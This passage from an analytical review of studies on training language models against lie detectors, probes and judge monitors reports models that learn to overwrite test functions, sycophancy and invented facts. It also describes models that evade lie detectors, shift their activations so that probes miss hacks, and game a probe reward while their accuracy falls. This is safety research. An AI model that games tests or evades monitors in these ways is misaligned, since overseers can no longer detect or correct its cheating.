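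Their detector was also trained on the same kind of data it later labelled, which is rarely possible in practice. The follow-up instead fitted detectors to lies from MASK, the benchmark of models under pressure to lie, and from a small set of true and false statements. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector to catch 90% of the lies in DolusChat and counted the honest answers it wrongly flagged.

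| Detector fitted to | Honest Llama answers flagged | Honest Qwen answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43 to 67% |
| True and false statements | 14% | not tested |

The trained models told about as many undetected lies as before, so in that sense the scheme still worked. But the detector saves the developer very little work if a careful labeller must check half of all honest answers. The same problem arose when Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted the detector to DolusChat's prewritten answers, then used it to label the model's own answers. At high TPRs, it flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers. Fitting the detector to the model's own answers avoided most of these false positives.

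These detectors also benefited from a threshold set using the labeled lies in DolusChat. A developer without such labels could not set the threshold for a 90% TPR and might not know how many lies the detector was missing.

### The four recommendations

Cundy and Gleave advise developers to use a detector with a true positive rate above 90% on relevant data, prefer algorithms that explore less, keep the model close to an honest reference model, and watch for evasion with a monitor not used for the labelling.

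The advice about TPR has the best support. Accurate detectors reduced lying in both studies, across two families of models and a wide range of sizes. But the advice is hard to follow because measuring the TPR "on relevant data" requires lies like those the model will tell, and the follow-up's detectors caught few of the spontaneous ones. *Did You Lie*, a forum post on lie detectors, reports a similar problem with 13 models trained to lie. Methods that used activations or the model's word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the share of honest answers left unflagged) of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie, where 0.50 is guessing.

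The evidence on the choice of algorithm comes from one set of experiments, in which DPO and GRPO gave very different results. This is a good reason to use DPO when either would do. It is a weaker reason for a developer who needs reinforcement learning for other purposes, since Cundy and Gleave note that methods like GRPO generally train better models.

Staying close to the reference model clearly helped when the detector was mediocre, and the follow-up's regressions suggest that the reference model's honesty also matters. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the most advanced models will accept a strong penalty for moving away from the reference model, because training for reasoning tends to use ever smaller values of beta, which sets the penalty's strength.

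The recommendation to keep a separate monitor has the least direct evidence, because neither study tested one as a safeguard during training. The closest test is the refitted probe, which missed as many lies as the original. A second probe fitted to the same kind of data would probably miss many of them too. A language model used as a monitor did reveal the evasion by comparing each answer with the facts, but this was possible only because DolusChat puts those facts in the conversation.

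## Probe penalties against reward hacking

Cundy and Gleave used a probe only to decide which responses a careful labeller should check. A probe can also be used during reinforcement learning to lower the reward of every response it flags. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on a model that learns to cheat at programming. A probe penalty had stopped the cheating completely in smaller experiments that the team published in December 2025, but most of the models still cheated in the 2026 study, which used more runs and a more general probe.

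### A coding task with a loophole

For the December experiments, the team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 LeetCode programming problems. An answer earned 3 points if it passed all the tests and 0.5 for being in the right format. Each prompt gave the name of the function that would run the tests. If the model defined a function with that name in its answer, that function replaced the real one, so the model could earn full marks with tests that never fail. The prompts did not mention that this was possible.

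An answer counted as a hack if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones. After 200 training steps, 79% of the model's answers to test problems were hacks, and another 14% were correct but still overwrote the tests. A model trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked in about 0% of its answers. The first model still hacked when the team changed the function's name for the final evaluation, so it had learned more than to write one particular name.

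### Penalty and screening in the first experiments

The team compared a penalty, which took 3 points from every flagged answer, with screening, which left flagged answers out of the update. They tried both with a ground-truth monitor that always detected hacks, and with versions of it that were wrong at random 10% or 30% of the time. They also tried Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge and a logistic probe at layer 34, which had an AUC of 0.99 on held-out data. Each combination of monitor and method had three runs with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems.

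With the ground-truth monitor, the hacking rate stayed at about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. The probe penalty also ended with 0% hacking, although the probe classified only about 80% of answers correctly during training. With the 90%-accurate version of the ground-truth monitor as the penalty, hacking averaged 15%. One bad run accounts for this average, and it must have ended with hacks in roughly 45% of its answers.

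Screening was less reliable. One of the three runs with the probe and two of the three with the judge ended in hacking. In the failed probe run, the probe eventually flagged more than half of all answers. The hacks it missed then made up a large share of the remaining answers and dominated the updates.

Screening has another weakness, which appeared even with perfect labels. It removes hacks but leaves in failed attempts at hacking and correct answers that also overwrite the tests, so training can still reinforce the habit of overwriting tests.

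Screening does less harm than a penalty when the monitor is wrong. Penalising a wrongly flagged answer discourages whatever was in it, including good code, while screening only discards the answer. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than models trained with a penalty.

### What three runs can show

The probe probably succeeded because it reacted to early signs of hacking as well as to hacks, as the team also suggested. A probe that flags failed attempts would look inaccurate under the strict definition of a hack, but penalising those attempts would help stop the behaviour before it spread.

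The accuracy figure is also misleading. No run with the probe penalty produced more than three hacks in about 51,000 answers, so nearly every answer the probe classified was hack-free. An accuracy of 80% therefore means the probe wrongly flagged about a fifth of them. The figure gives almost no information about how many hacks the probe would have caught, which matters more for a penalty.

Chance is a third explanation. A method that fails in one run out of three will still produce three clean runs 30% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, three clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%. The results with simulated monitors were noisy enough that one penalty run with the 90%-accurate monitor had more than 20% hacking, while none with the 70%-accurate monitor did.

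The comparison between penalty and screening is uncertain for the same reason. Across all five monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four of the fifteen screening runs and one of the fifteen penalty runs. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about a third of the time.

Cost limits the number of runs. The project's Manifund funding page, *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*, lists a computing bill of $7,909 for November and December 2025. An outside user comments there that the code replicates. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an intermediate version of the work listed by the ICLR 2026 conference, still describes such methods as a viable path but notes that monitors are imperfect and that runs vary.

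### Ten runs and a more general probe

In the follow-up, Wong and colleagues used ten seeds for each setup, doubled the coding runs to 400 steps, and changed the probe. The December probe was trained on examples of the same hack it was meant to detect, which a developer would not normally have in advance. The new one was trained on general datasets of deceptive and sycophantic responses. On coding answers, it had an AUC of 0.84 and detected 51% of hacks at the standard threshold.

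Most runs with this probe as a penalty ended in reward hacking, and so did most runs with a large language model as the judge. Models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained model.

The December result partly held up. Wong and colleagues fitted a probe to hacks from three earlier unmonitored runs, and it had an AUC of 0.983. The probe prevented hacking in reruns with the same three seeds and suppressed it in seven runs with new seeds. So the two studies probably differ more because of the kind of probe than because of chance in the December result.

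The rewards show why a probe that catches half the hacks is too weak. Suppose the model solves a problem honestly with probability s, and the penalty is 3. A hack earns 3.5 minus 3 times the TPR on average. An honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s minus 3 times the FPR. Hacking therefore pays better whenever

s < 1 − (TPR − FPR)

The break-even point is a solve rate of 20% for a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time on both hacks and honest answers. Wong and colleagues calculate that with this monitor, once the model solves about 35% of problems, an honest attempt earns a reward of about 1.25 and a hack earns 0.8. But GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so hacking still earns more than an honest attempt on the hardest problems. The table gives the break-even point for the general probe at the three thresholds Wong and colleagues tried.

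| Intended FPR | Hacks caught | Other answers flagged | Hacking pays below a solve rate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.8% | 88% |
| 5% | 51% | 9.6% | 59% |
| 10% | 88% | 40% | 52% |

The model solved only about 20% of the training problems at the start, so hacking had a higher expected reward than honest work on most of them at every threshold. Doubling the penalty doubles the effect of the gap between TPR and FPR, which at the 5% setting would lower the break-even solve rate from 59% to 17%.

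The formula assumes that the monitor's errors are random. Wong and colleagues found that simulated monitors with random errors matched or beat real ones of the same or higher accuracy, and they conclude that a monitor's resistance to adaptation may matter more than its initial accuracy. The 70%-accurate simulated monitor has a break-even point of 60%, almost the same as the probe's at the 5% setting. The model being trained therefore starts with nearly the same incentives under either monitor, so comparing the two is a fairer test of whether predictable errors do extra harm.

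Easier problems should reduce reward hacking, because honest attempts succeed more often. Wong and colleagues replaced the training problems with ones that the model initially solved 49% of the time. Without any monitor, hacking took over in 60% of runs instead of 100%, and started about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs to 800 steps barely changed the results, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking.

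### The activations changed without a gradient

The probe read the activations of the model being trained, but no gradient passed back through it, so the penalty put no direct pressure on those activations. To test whether the activations changed anyway, Wong and colleagues ran the same answers through the trained model and the original one and compared the probe's scores. They call the difference representation drift. A negative value means the probe scored the trained model's activations as less indicative of reward hacking than the original's.

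The average drift was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. In every examined run with a probe penalty, the model first produced hacks that the probe would also have missed on the original model, and the drift came after hacking had become common. Existing gaps in what the probe could detect let the hacking start, and the change in the activations then made the hacking harder to detect.

Some of this drift might have happened without the penalty, but two results suggest that ordinary training doesn't fully explain it. Drift was large at layer 22, which the probe read, smaller at layer 18, and absent at layer 9, while layers after 22 moved slightly in the opposite direction. When Wong and colleagues used the same kind of probe for screening, some runs still ended in hacking but none of those runs showed drift, so hacking alone doesn't seem to cause it.

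This may happen because GRPO strengthens whatever internal processing led to low-scoring answers, including the activations the probe reads. The result conflicts with the finding that Bottman and Oblomkov cite from *Shaping & Monitoring Models*, that a probe stays largely reliable when training uses its score without a gradient. At least with this probe and this task, dropping the gradient is a weaker safeguard than that finding suggests.

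Drift can also occur when the model never cheats. The probe fitted to earlier hacks showed no drift in reruns with the same seeds, but an average drift of −0.32 with new seeds. It suppressed hacking in both cases. In another run, which had no hacks, the general probe's threshold was so low that it initially flagged about 60% of answers, all of them false positives. The penalty reduced these false positives until the probe flagged almost nothing.

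The probe became less effective during that run, even though the run looked like a complete success. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on a separate set of known hacks, it caught 89% before training and 48% afterwards. If the model had started hacking later, the probe would have missed about half of it. This is a single run, but it shows why good behaviour during training doesn't guarantee that a probe still works. The penalty applies to false positives as strongly as to real hacks, and both can teach the model to lower its probe score.

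### How strong the penalty should be

A weak penalty fails to stop hacking, but a strong one gives the model a stronger incentive to lower the probe's score. Wong and colleagues measured a penalty's strength by dividing its average size by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. For example, if a monitor flags 40% of answers and each flagged answer loses 3 points, the average penalty is 1.2. A model that solves 20% of the problems earns about 1.1 from everything else, so the penalty is larger than the rest of its reward.

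Stronger penalties correlated with less hacking (−0.65) and with more negative drift (−0.24). The second correlation is weak, though statistically significant. Penalties with a low weight or a strict threshold did not reduce hacking. In those runs the model didn't need to evade the probe, because hacking yielded enough reward despite the occasional penalty.

At the other extreme, Wong and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the probe's score and gave it twice the weight of a correct answer. Nearly every answer lost some reward under this scheme, so the penalty outweighed the reward for correct code. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped solving problems and settled on useless answers with low probe scores. Wong and colleagues count these runs as failures, but a developer who measured only hacking would have counted them as successes because they contained no hacks.

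Screening with probes prevented drift but still allowed hacking. Even with perfect labels from the ground-truth monitor, hacking took over in four of ten runs once more seeds were tried. If the true failure rate is 40%, three runs would all succeed about 22% of the time, so the cleaner December result is not very surprising.

The choice between penalty and screening therefore depends partly on what the developer wants to protect. A penalty gives better control over behaviour if the monitor is accurate enough. Screening better keeps a probe usable after training, but it needs a monitor that also removes attempted hacks and other related behaviour. Wong and colleagues recommend using probes for screening, with a threshold low enough to catch most hacks, even though this produces many false positives.

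Screening judges offered no clear benefit, and using a more capable judge worked better. The judges scored fairly similarly in tests before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it. Evasion also carried over between judges. In three runs where the training judge lost 43% of its accuracy, three other judges lost 30 to 34% on the same answers. The separate monitor that Cundy and Gleave recommend is therefore less independent than it looks if it shares the training monitor's weaknesses.

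### Redesigned monitors on two other tasks

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two tasks where cheating is less clear-cut. In a medical chat task, the model answered patients' questions, half of which suggested a wrong diagnosis. It earned 1 point for agreeing with a real physician's answer and half a point for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient, so it could cheat by being sycophantic. In a biography task, the reward gave double weight to the number of facts, and the model learned to invent facts.

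The redesigned setups used easier training data and lower thresholds. Probes screened answers instead of penalising them, and a more capable model was the judge. The table shows how much the rate of reward hacking changed compared with training without a monitor.

| Task | Monitor | Original design | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | no reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | some reduction | −23.2 points |
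| Biographies | Probe | no reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | no reduction | −86.2 points |

The medical probe was a poor classifier, with an AUC of 0.65. Lowering its threshold raised the share of sycophantic answers it caught from 18% to 75%, but also raised the false positive rate from 10% to 48%. Screening then kept a quarter of the sycophantic answers and about half of the others, which halved the odds of reinforcing a sycophantic one. The model's medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Part of the improvement came from the easier data rather than the probe.

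The biography probe failed. It detected 68% of the hallucinated examples in its own data but only about 30% of the invented biographies that appeared during training. Even after the redesign, only 11% of the facts in the models' biographies were correct, compared with 23% before training and 32% with the best judge.

These results are more mixed than the abstract in the ICML 2026 listing for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* suggests. That abstract reports that the new monitors cut hacking "across seeds from 70-100% to 0%". The full paper's abstract now claims only that some interventions returned hacking to its level before training. The older figures may count whole runs while the full paper counts answers, but the biography probe is an exception under either measure. Wong and colleagues also say that no method fully removed reward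 hacking without some loss of performance.

### A penalty on taking shortcuts

A developer who doesn't know how a model will cheat can't collect examples of the cheating in advance. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, avoid this problem by building their probe from pairs of ordinary sentences. In one pair, the writer's performance is measured by the number of closed support tickets. The writer plans to close tickets without fixing anything in one sentence, and to fix the underlying problem in the other.

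The researchers wrote 80 pairs, each with an honest sentence and a shortcut sentence, and used 60 of them to find a direction. For each of the 60, they subtracted the honest sentence's activation from the shortcut sentence's activation, then averaged the differences to get the direction vector d. A response with activation h gets the score s = h·d. They tested d on the remaining 20 pairs, and the shortcut sentence scored higher in all of them. On programming answers, the scores separated hacks from other answers with an AUC of 0.97, while directions for unrelated properties such as formality reached only 0.51 to 0.57.

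Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, with a loophole much like the one in the December experiments. Both models tried to overwrite the tests almost immediately, but at first their solutions failed even the tests they had written themselves. After about ten steps they turned to honest solutions, which seldom worked, and after about 25 steps they went back to overwriting the tests, this time successfully. They returned to hacking sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. This agrees with Wong and colleagues' results on easier problems, where hacking also spread faster when honest work was rewarded less.

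Their method, called Advantage Modification, changes the rewards before GRPO compares them. Within each group of answers to one problem, it converts the scores to

z = (s − group average) / (group standard deviation)

with a minimum of 0.1 for the standard deviation. Only answers with above-average scores lose reward. The additive version subtracts α·max(z, 0), with α set to 2. The multiplicative version multiplies the reward of those answers by 1 − α·sigmoid(z).

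For example, a group of four answers might contain one hack, one correct solution and two wrong answers. If the hack has a shortcut score of 3 and the others each have 1, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The hack's z-score is then 1.73, and the others each have −0.58.

| Answer | Original reward | Reward, additive | Reward, multiplicative | Advantage, plain GRPO | Advantage, additive | Advantage, multiplicative |
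|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 3.5 | 0.04 | −2.45 | 1.00 | −0.80 | −1.41 |
| Correct | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.00 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.46 | −0.01 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Plain GRPO reinforces the hack as strongly as the correct solution. Both versions of the penalty make the hack less likely and the correct solution more likely.

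With α at 2, the multiplicative version is much harsher than the discount Wu and Tang describe. The sigmoid of any positive number is more than 0.5, so the multiplier is always negative and makes a positive reward negative. With α at 1, the hack in the example would keep a reward of 0.53, slightly more than an honest wrong answer earns. This may explain why raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's hack rate from 84.0% to 24.9%, while raising it further made little difference.

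The same rule also removes the reward from a correct answer whose score is only slightly above average. The model still seems to learn, perhaps because other correct answers in the group keep their rewards. When Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini without the loophole, it solved 15.0% of problems with the multiplicative penalty and 15.2% with no penalty.

The penalty was one-sided so that the model would gain nothing from pushing its shortcut scores lower. But GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so penalising some answers raises the advantage of all the others, as the table shows for the wrong ones. If every answer in a group were a successful hack, those with above-average scores would lose reward and the rest would keep 3.5. Training would then favour the hacks with the lowest scores, which would directly encourage the model to game the probe.

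### Where the score must come from

Wu and Tang's description of the method appears to contain a mistake. They write that they read the score from the activations at the last token of the prompt. A language model computes these activations before it writes any of the answer, and all the answers in a group share one prompt, so they would all have the same score. Every answer would then have a z of 0, so neither version of the penalty would change any reward, and the method would be identical to plain GRPO.

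That can't have produced their results, because hack rates fell sharply, and a shared score could not separate hacks from honest answers to the same problem. Elsewhere, they describe computing a score from each answer's own activations. Most likely, their code reads the answer's tokens and the text is wrong. Anyone repeating the experiment would still need to know whether the code uses the last token or an average, since this choice can change how well a probe works.

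### How well the shortcut penalty worked

The table gives the results for models trained with the loophole. Wu and Tang measured hacking with the loophole open and the pass rate with it closed, so a model could not raise its pass rate by cheating.

| Method | Phi-4-mini, hacks | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hacks | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
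| Removing the direction while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Additive shortcut penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative shortcut penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The multiplicative version did best on every measure. It also reduced hacking in two Qwen3 models, from 79.0% to 18.1% at 4 billion parameters and from 75.2% to 16.0% at 8 billion. But the models still hacked in 15 to 25% of their answers, compared with 2 to 3% for Phi-4-mini and Llama models trained without the loophole.

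The judge is the most important comparison because it also needed no examples of the hack. It was Claude Haiku 4.5, asked generally whether an answer exploited the evaluator. It did much better than the additive shortcut penalty but seven to nine points worse than the multiplicative one. Wu and Tang chose α using results from Phi-4-mini and don't report variation between seeds for these final hack rates, so the multiplicative penalty's lead over the judge may be smaller than it looks. They attribute the judge's weaker result to its acting only during generation, which contradicts their description of it as a training penalty.

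The study also does not show whether the remaining hacks escaped the probe. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction barely changed during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original. But they checked this on models trained without the penalty, whose training did not reward lower shortcut scores. The relevant check would be to score the penalised models' hacks on both the original model and the trained one, as Wong and colleagues did.

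### What a probe adds when the cheating is visible

In all of these programming experiments, a developer could catch every hack without a probe by running a text search for a new definition of the test function. Wu and Tang say that restricting a model's access to the tests is generally simpler than their method, and that they chose the loophole because it makes hacking easy to study.

The forum author who argues that probes add little in checkable tasks tested a similar case. The author trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic and planted a bug that made the answer checker accept one particular wrong value. At first the model did not find the bug. When the author printed the wrong value in the prompt and showed an example of copying it, the model switched to copying within about five training steps.

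A linear probe on the model's activations detected the copying with an AUC of 0.998. But comparing the answer with the number in the prompt detected it perfectly, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. The probe could not warn of copying before the model started writing, which would have been its one advantage over checking the output. Its AUC at the last token of the prompt was only 0.565.

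The author then tried to produce a better-hidden hack by requiring at least four lines of working. The model learned to do the arithmetic instead, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. It could still have written plausible steps that ended in the accepted wrong value, but it almost never did, so GRPO had no such answers to reinforce. The experiment used one tiny model and one seed, though, and a more capable model might well try such answers.

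A probe is more likely to be useful when the developer doesn't know what to search for. The general deception probe and the shortcut direction are meant for this situation, and neither needs a description of the loophole. A language-model judge doesn't need one either, which makes it the fairer comparison. So far, judges have usually done about as well as probes or better, with the multiplicative shortcut penalty as the main exception. In the medical task, the redesigned probe and judge reduced sycophancy by almost the same amount, and in the biography task the judge did far better.

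Probes take much less compute than judges, which could justify using one even when it is no more accurate. The case for probes would be stronger if they worked against cheating that neither a program nor a judge can recognise from the answer. None of these experiments included such cheating, because the researchers had to recognise the cheating to count it.

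## Probes as a reward for factual or correct answers

The reward-hacking experiments used probes to penalize cheating. A probe can also reward a model for something the developer wants, such as accuracy. Two experiments from 2026 tried this, with opposite results. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining the inside of AI models, used probes to train a model to correct its own false claims, and false claims fell by more than half. Two Stanford students used a probe to reward correct arithmetic, and their model's accuracy fell by more than half.

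Goodfire made all the RLFR measurements below and has a commercial interest in the result. Its home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, cites the result beside a pitch for Silico, a platform for debugging and training models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* describes Silico as a research agent that costs $1,000 a month.

### How RLFR rewards a correction

Prasad and colleagues call their method RLFR, for reinforcement learning from feature rewards. They applied it to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open chat model from Google with 12 billion parameters, which they prompted for long, detailed answers to factual questions. The average answer contained about 64 checkable claims, 17 or 18 of them false.

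Training the probes first required labelled data. The original model wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, extracted around 5 million claims from them. Gemini then checked each claim twice with web search and kept a label only when both checks agreed. It found 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported, and could not settle the rest.

Next, the original model was shown each unsupported claim again and chose to maintain, correct or retract it. It maintained 39% of them. Gemini graded the rest and found that 69% of the retractions withdrew the right thing, but only 15% of the corrections fixed the error. Prasad and colleagues fitted four probes to all these labels.

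| Probe | What it estimates | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | 0.88 |
| Classification | Whether a claim is false | 0.94 |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the false claim | 0.88 |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the false claim | 0.88 |

These probes are larger than the linear probes in most of the earlier experiments. The localisation probe is a small four-layer network, and the other three learn how to weight the tokens.

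In each round of training, the model writes answers, and the first two probes flag claims with a score of at least 0.7 for being false. The model then makes 32 attempts to deal with each flagged claim. In one example, the model wrote that Babe Ruth won 12 World Series titles, then corrected the number to seven. The correction or retraction probe scores each attempt, and training favours attempts that score above the average for the same claim.

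The probe's score is only part of the reward. The original model also judges the text of each attempt. An unreadable attempt earns −0.2, and one that is vague or does not do what it set out to do earns nothing. A correction that passes earns its probe score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. A retraction earns

0.65 × (probe score − λ)

with the same limits on the part in brackets. The penalty λ starts at zero and rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the attempts that count. Without it, the model would have little reason to attempt the harder task. If the probes are well calibrated, an average retraction by the original model would earn about 0.65 × 0.69 = 0.45 and an average correction about 0.15.

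During training, all four probes read activations from a frozen copy of the starting model, so the policy could not raise its reward by changing its own activations. Prasad and colleagues replaced the reference model for the KL penalty with the current policy every 192 steps, so the frozen copy could not also serve as the reference model throughout the run.

### Where the 58% comes from

The main result is a 58% drop in false claims on 999 test prompts about biography, medicine, law and academic citations. This figure is for the full system, which still uses the probes after training. The probes flag claims as the model writes, the model makes 32 attempts at each flagged claim, and the system inserts the best attempt into the answer before the model continues. The table shows the average number of false claims per answer at each stage, using the paper's full results for three seeds.

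| Stage | False claims per answer | Fall, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections and retractions inserted | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After crediting the claims they resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

A developer who deployed only the trained weights would get just the first 10 points. These are a side effect, because the reward applies to the corrections and retractions, not to the original answer.

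The 35 points come from what the model writes after an insertion. An early correction can stop later claims from building on the error, and Prasad and colleagues suspect that it also makes the model more careful in general. Much of this effect occurs without training. When they monitored the original model in the same way and inserted the corrections it wrote, false claims fell by about 31%.

| System | Trained model alone | Effect on later text | Claims resolved | Total fall |
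|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with monitoring | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31% |
| Trained model, corrections kept separate | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31% |
| Trained model, one attempt inserted | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57% |
| Trained model, best of 32 inserted | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58% |

So roughly 26 of the 58 points come from reinforcement learning, one or two from choosing the best of 32 attempts, and the other 31 from using probes as monitors.

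The last 13 points are a net figure. On average, the full system resolved 3.1 false claims per answer but also withdrew or "corrected" 0.9 true ones. The resolved claims remain in the text, followed by a retraction or correction.

### What the model learned to do with a flagged claim

The table shows what happened to false claims the monitor caught, when the model made one attempt at each and the system kept it out of the answer.

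| Training steps | Corrected | Retracted | Not resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 83% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 47% |
| 96 | 10% | 21% | 69% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 48% |

The model learned to retract claims before it learned to correct them, as expected from the reward values. The rising penalty on retractions probably then pushed it towards corrections, many of which failed at first. By the end it resolved about as many claims as it had at step 60, but it corrected a third of them instead of a twentieth. Whether the extra 300 steps were worthwhile depends on how much more useful a correction is to the user than a warning to check. Those steps also produced nearly all of the 10-point fall in the model's own false claims.

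Training also made the model worse at overriding the monitor's mistakes. The original model maintained about 37% of the true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged, while the trained model maintained almost none. This happened because the reward rules give credit for good corrections and retractions but none for standing by a claim. Most flagged claims were false, so giving way every time was a good policy. Almost every false alarm now makes the model correct or retract a true claim, so the system depends heavily on the monitor's precision.

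A bad retraction can also ruin the rest of an answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the trained model retracted its claim that the case existed, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of failure in about 3% of answers.

### Did the model game the reward probes?

The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce false claims simply by making fewer claims. With corrections inserted, the average was 59.1, a drop too small to explain why the share of claims that were false fell from 28% to 16%. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers without insertions, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, so the answers don't seem to have become worse in other ways.

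Nine of ten standard benchmark scores moved by a point or less. The exception was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which fell from 69.2 to 67.2. MMLU has around 14,000 questions, so the drop is probably not due to chance. The loss is small, but slightly awkward for a method meant to improve factual accuracy.

The monitoring probes kept most of their accuracy when applied to the trained model's activations. In the full system, 85% of their flags were correct (precision) and they caught 56% of false claims (recall, or TPR). With corrections kept out of the answer, the figures were 88% and 61%. They had caught about 62% of the original model's false claims in both settings. Training never rewarded or penalised the model for its scores on these probes, so the results are evidence of how the probes handle ordinary drift, but don't show whether they would resist gaming.

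Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes, which training had optimised against, to pick the best of 32 attempts by the trained model. They ran the probes on activations from either the trained model or the frozen copy of the original, and the choice made no practical difference. The system resolved 55.3% of caught false claims with the trained model's activations and 55.5% with the frozen copy's.

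This is a fairly weak test. A single attempt by the trained model already resolves 52%, so selection adds only about three points however well the probe works. A reward probe that had lost much of its accuracy might still have come close to 55%. Comparing the probes' AUC on the trained model's own attempts with the earlier 0.88 would be more informative.

Gemini's grades are better evidence against gaming because they don't use activations. By those grades, the share of caught false claims that the model resolved in one attempt rose from 17% to 52%. This share would not have tripled if the model had only learned to score well on the probes. Some gaming is still possible, because nearly half of the attempts failed and the paper includes a failed correction that scored 0.785.

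Gemini also labelled the probes' training data, so a model that learned to write claims Gemini wrongly accepts would score well on both the reward and the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked the labels on over 500 examples by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

In a web post about the work, Prasad and colleagues conclude that changing behaviour was "far easier than changing representations". Their experiment can't support that comparison, because the probe scores a frozen copy of the model, so changing the trained model's representations doesn't itself increase the reward. The paper claims only that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe in this case, and acknowledges that further training might change that.

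### The cost of the reward

Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818: 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors at $2.40 an hour each. Having Gemini grade the same attempts with web search would have cost

32,768 attempts × 300 steps × $0.035 per search = $344,064

or about 90 times as much. This counts only the search fees, so the real price would be higher. (Their web post gives a lower cost for the probes, about $2,500 for 360 steps.)

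The $3,818 excludes the cost of the labels for the probes, which also came from Gemini. The following estimates assume the same price per search and one search per request. Checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten would cost about $35,000, and grading 660,000 corrections and retractions would cost another $23,000. A first run would then cost roughly $62,000, less than a fifth of the Gemini figure. Using probes becomes nearly 90 times cheaper only if the developer reuses them over many runs.

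Two alternatives to the probe reward did worse in limited tests. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's own written judgements as the reward, and the model began to make more false claims. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on the data behind the correction probe, which raised the rate of successful corrections by only 2 to 4%. They didn't repeat the first test with their final method, and they found the second approach too expensive to scale up.

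### A more accurate probe that failed

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) reports a very different outcome. It is an unreviewed project report for a Stanford course, but its task, Countdown, has an advantage over RLFR's because a program can check every answer exactly. In Countdown, the model must combine three or four numbers, using each once, to reach a target.

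They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B using the checking program's verdict as the reward. A linear probe at layer 16 could then tell correct responses from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.88 for the RLFR reward probes. Next, they continued training with the probe's score as the reward and used the program only to track the results.

| Step | Average probe score | Average verifier score |
|---|---|---|
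| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

For about 30 steps, the two scores stayed close together. The probe's score then climbed almost to its maximum while the model got worse at arithmetic. A developer without the checking program would have seen only steady improvement.

The report's abstract gives the damage as 25 percentage points, which is the fall in the last column. On held-out problems, accuracy fell by 31 points, from 55% to 24%. The figures probably differ because the checking program gives 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. If the last column is an average of these scores, its final value of 0.32 corresponds to an accuracy of about 25%, close to the held-out result.

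A second run started from a weaker model that had not yet undergone any reinforcement learning. The probe's score again reached 0.99, and held-out accuracy fell from 29% to 7%. In the probe's training data, correct responses tended to share a surface feature unrelated to the arithmetic. After this run, every response had the feature, and its correlation with correctness had dropped from 0.32 to 0.03.

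Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that training changed the role of the probe's direction inside the model. Before the probe was used as the reward, adding that direction to the activations had no clear effect on accuracy. After training, adding it at one of three strengths gave accuracy 8.3 points higher than adding a random direction. This evidence is weak because the test used 97 partial responses, so the standard error of the difference is about six points, and because accuracy was only 1.6 points higher than with the activations unchanged.

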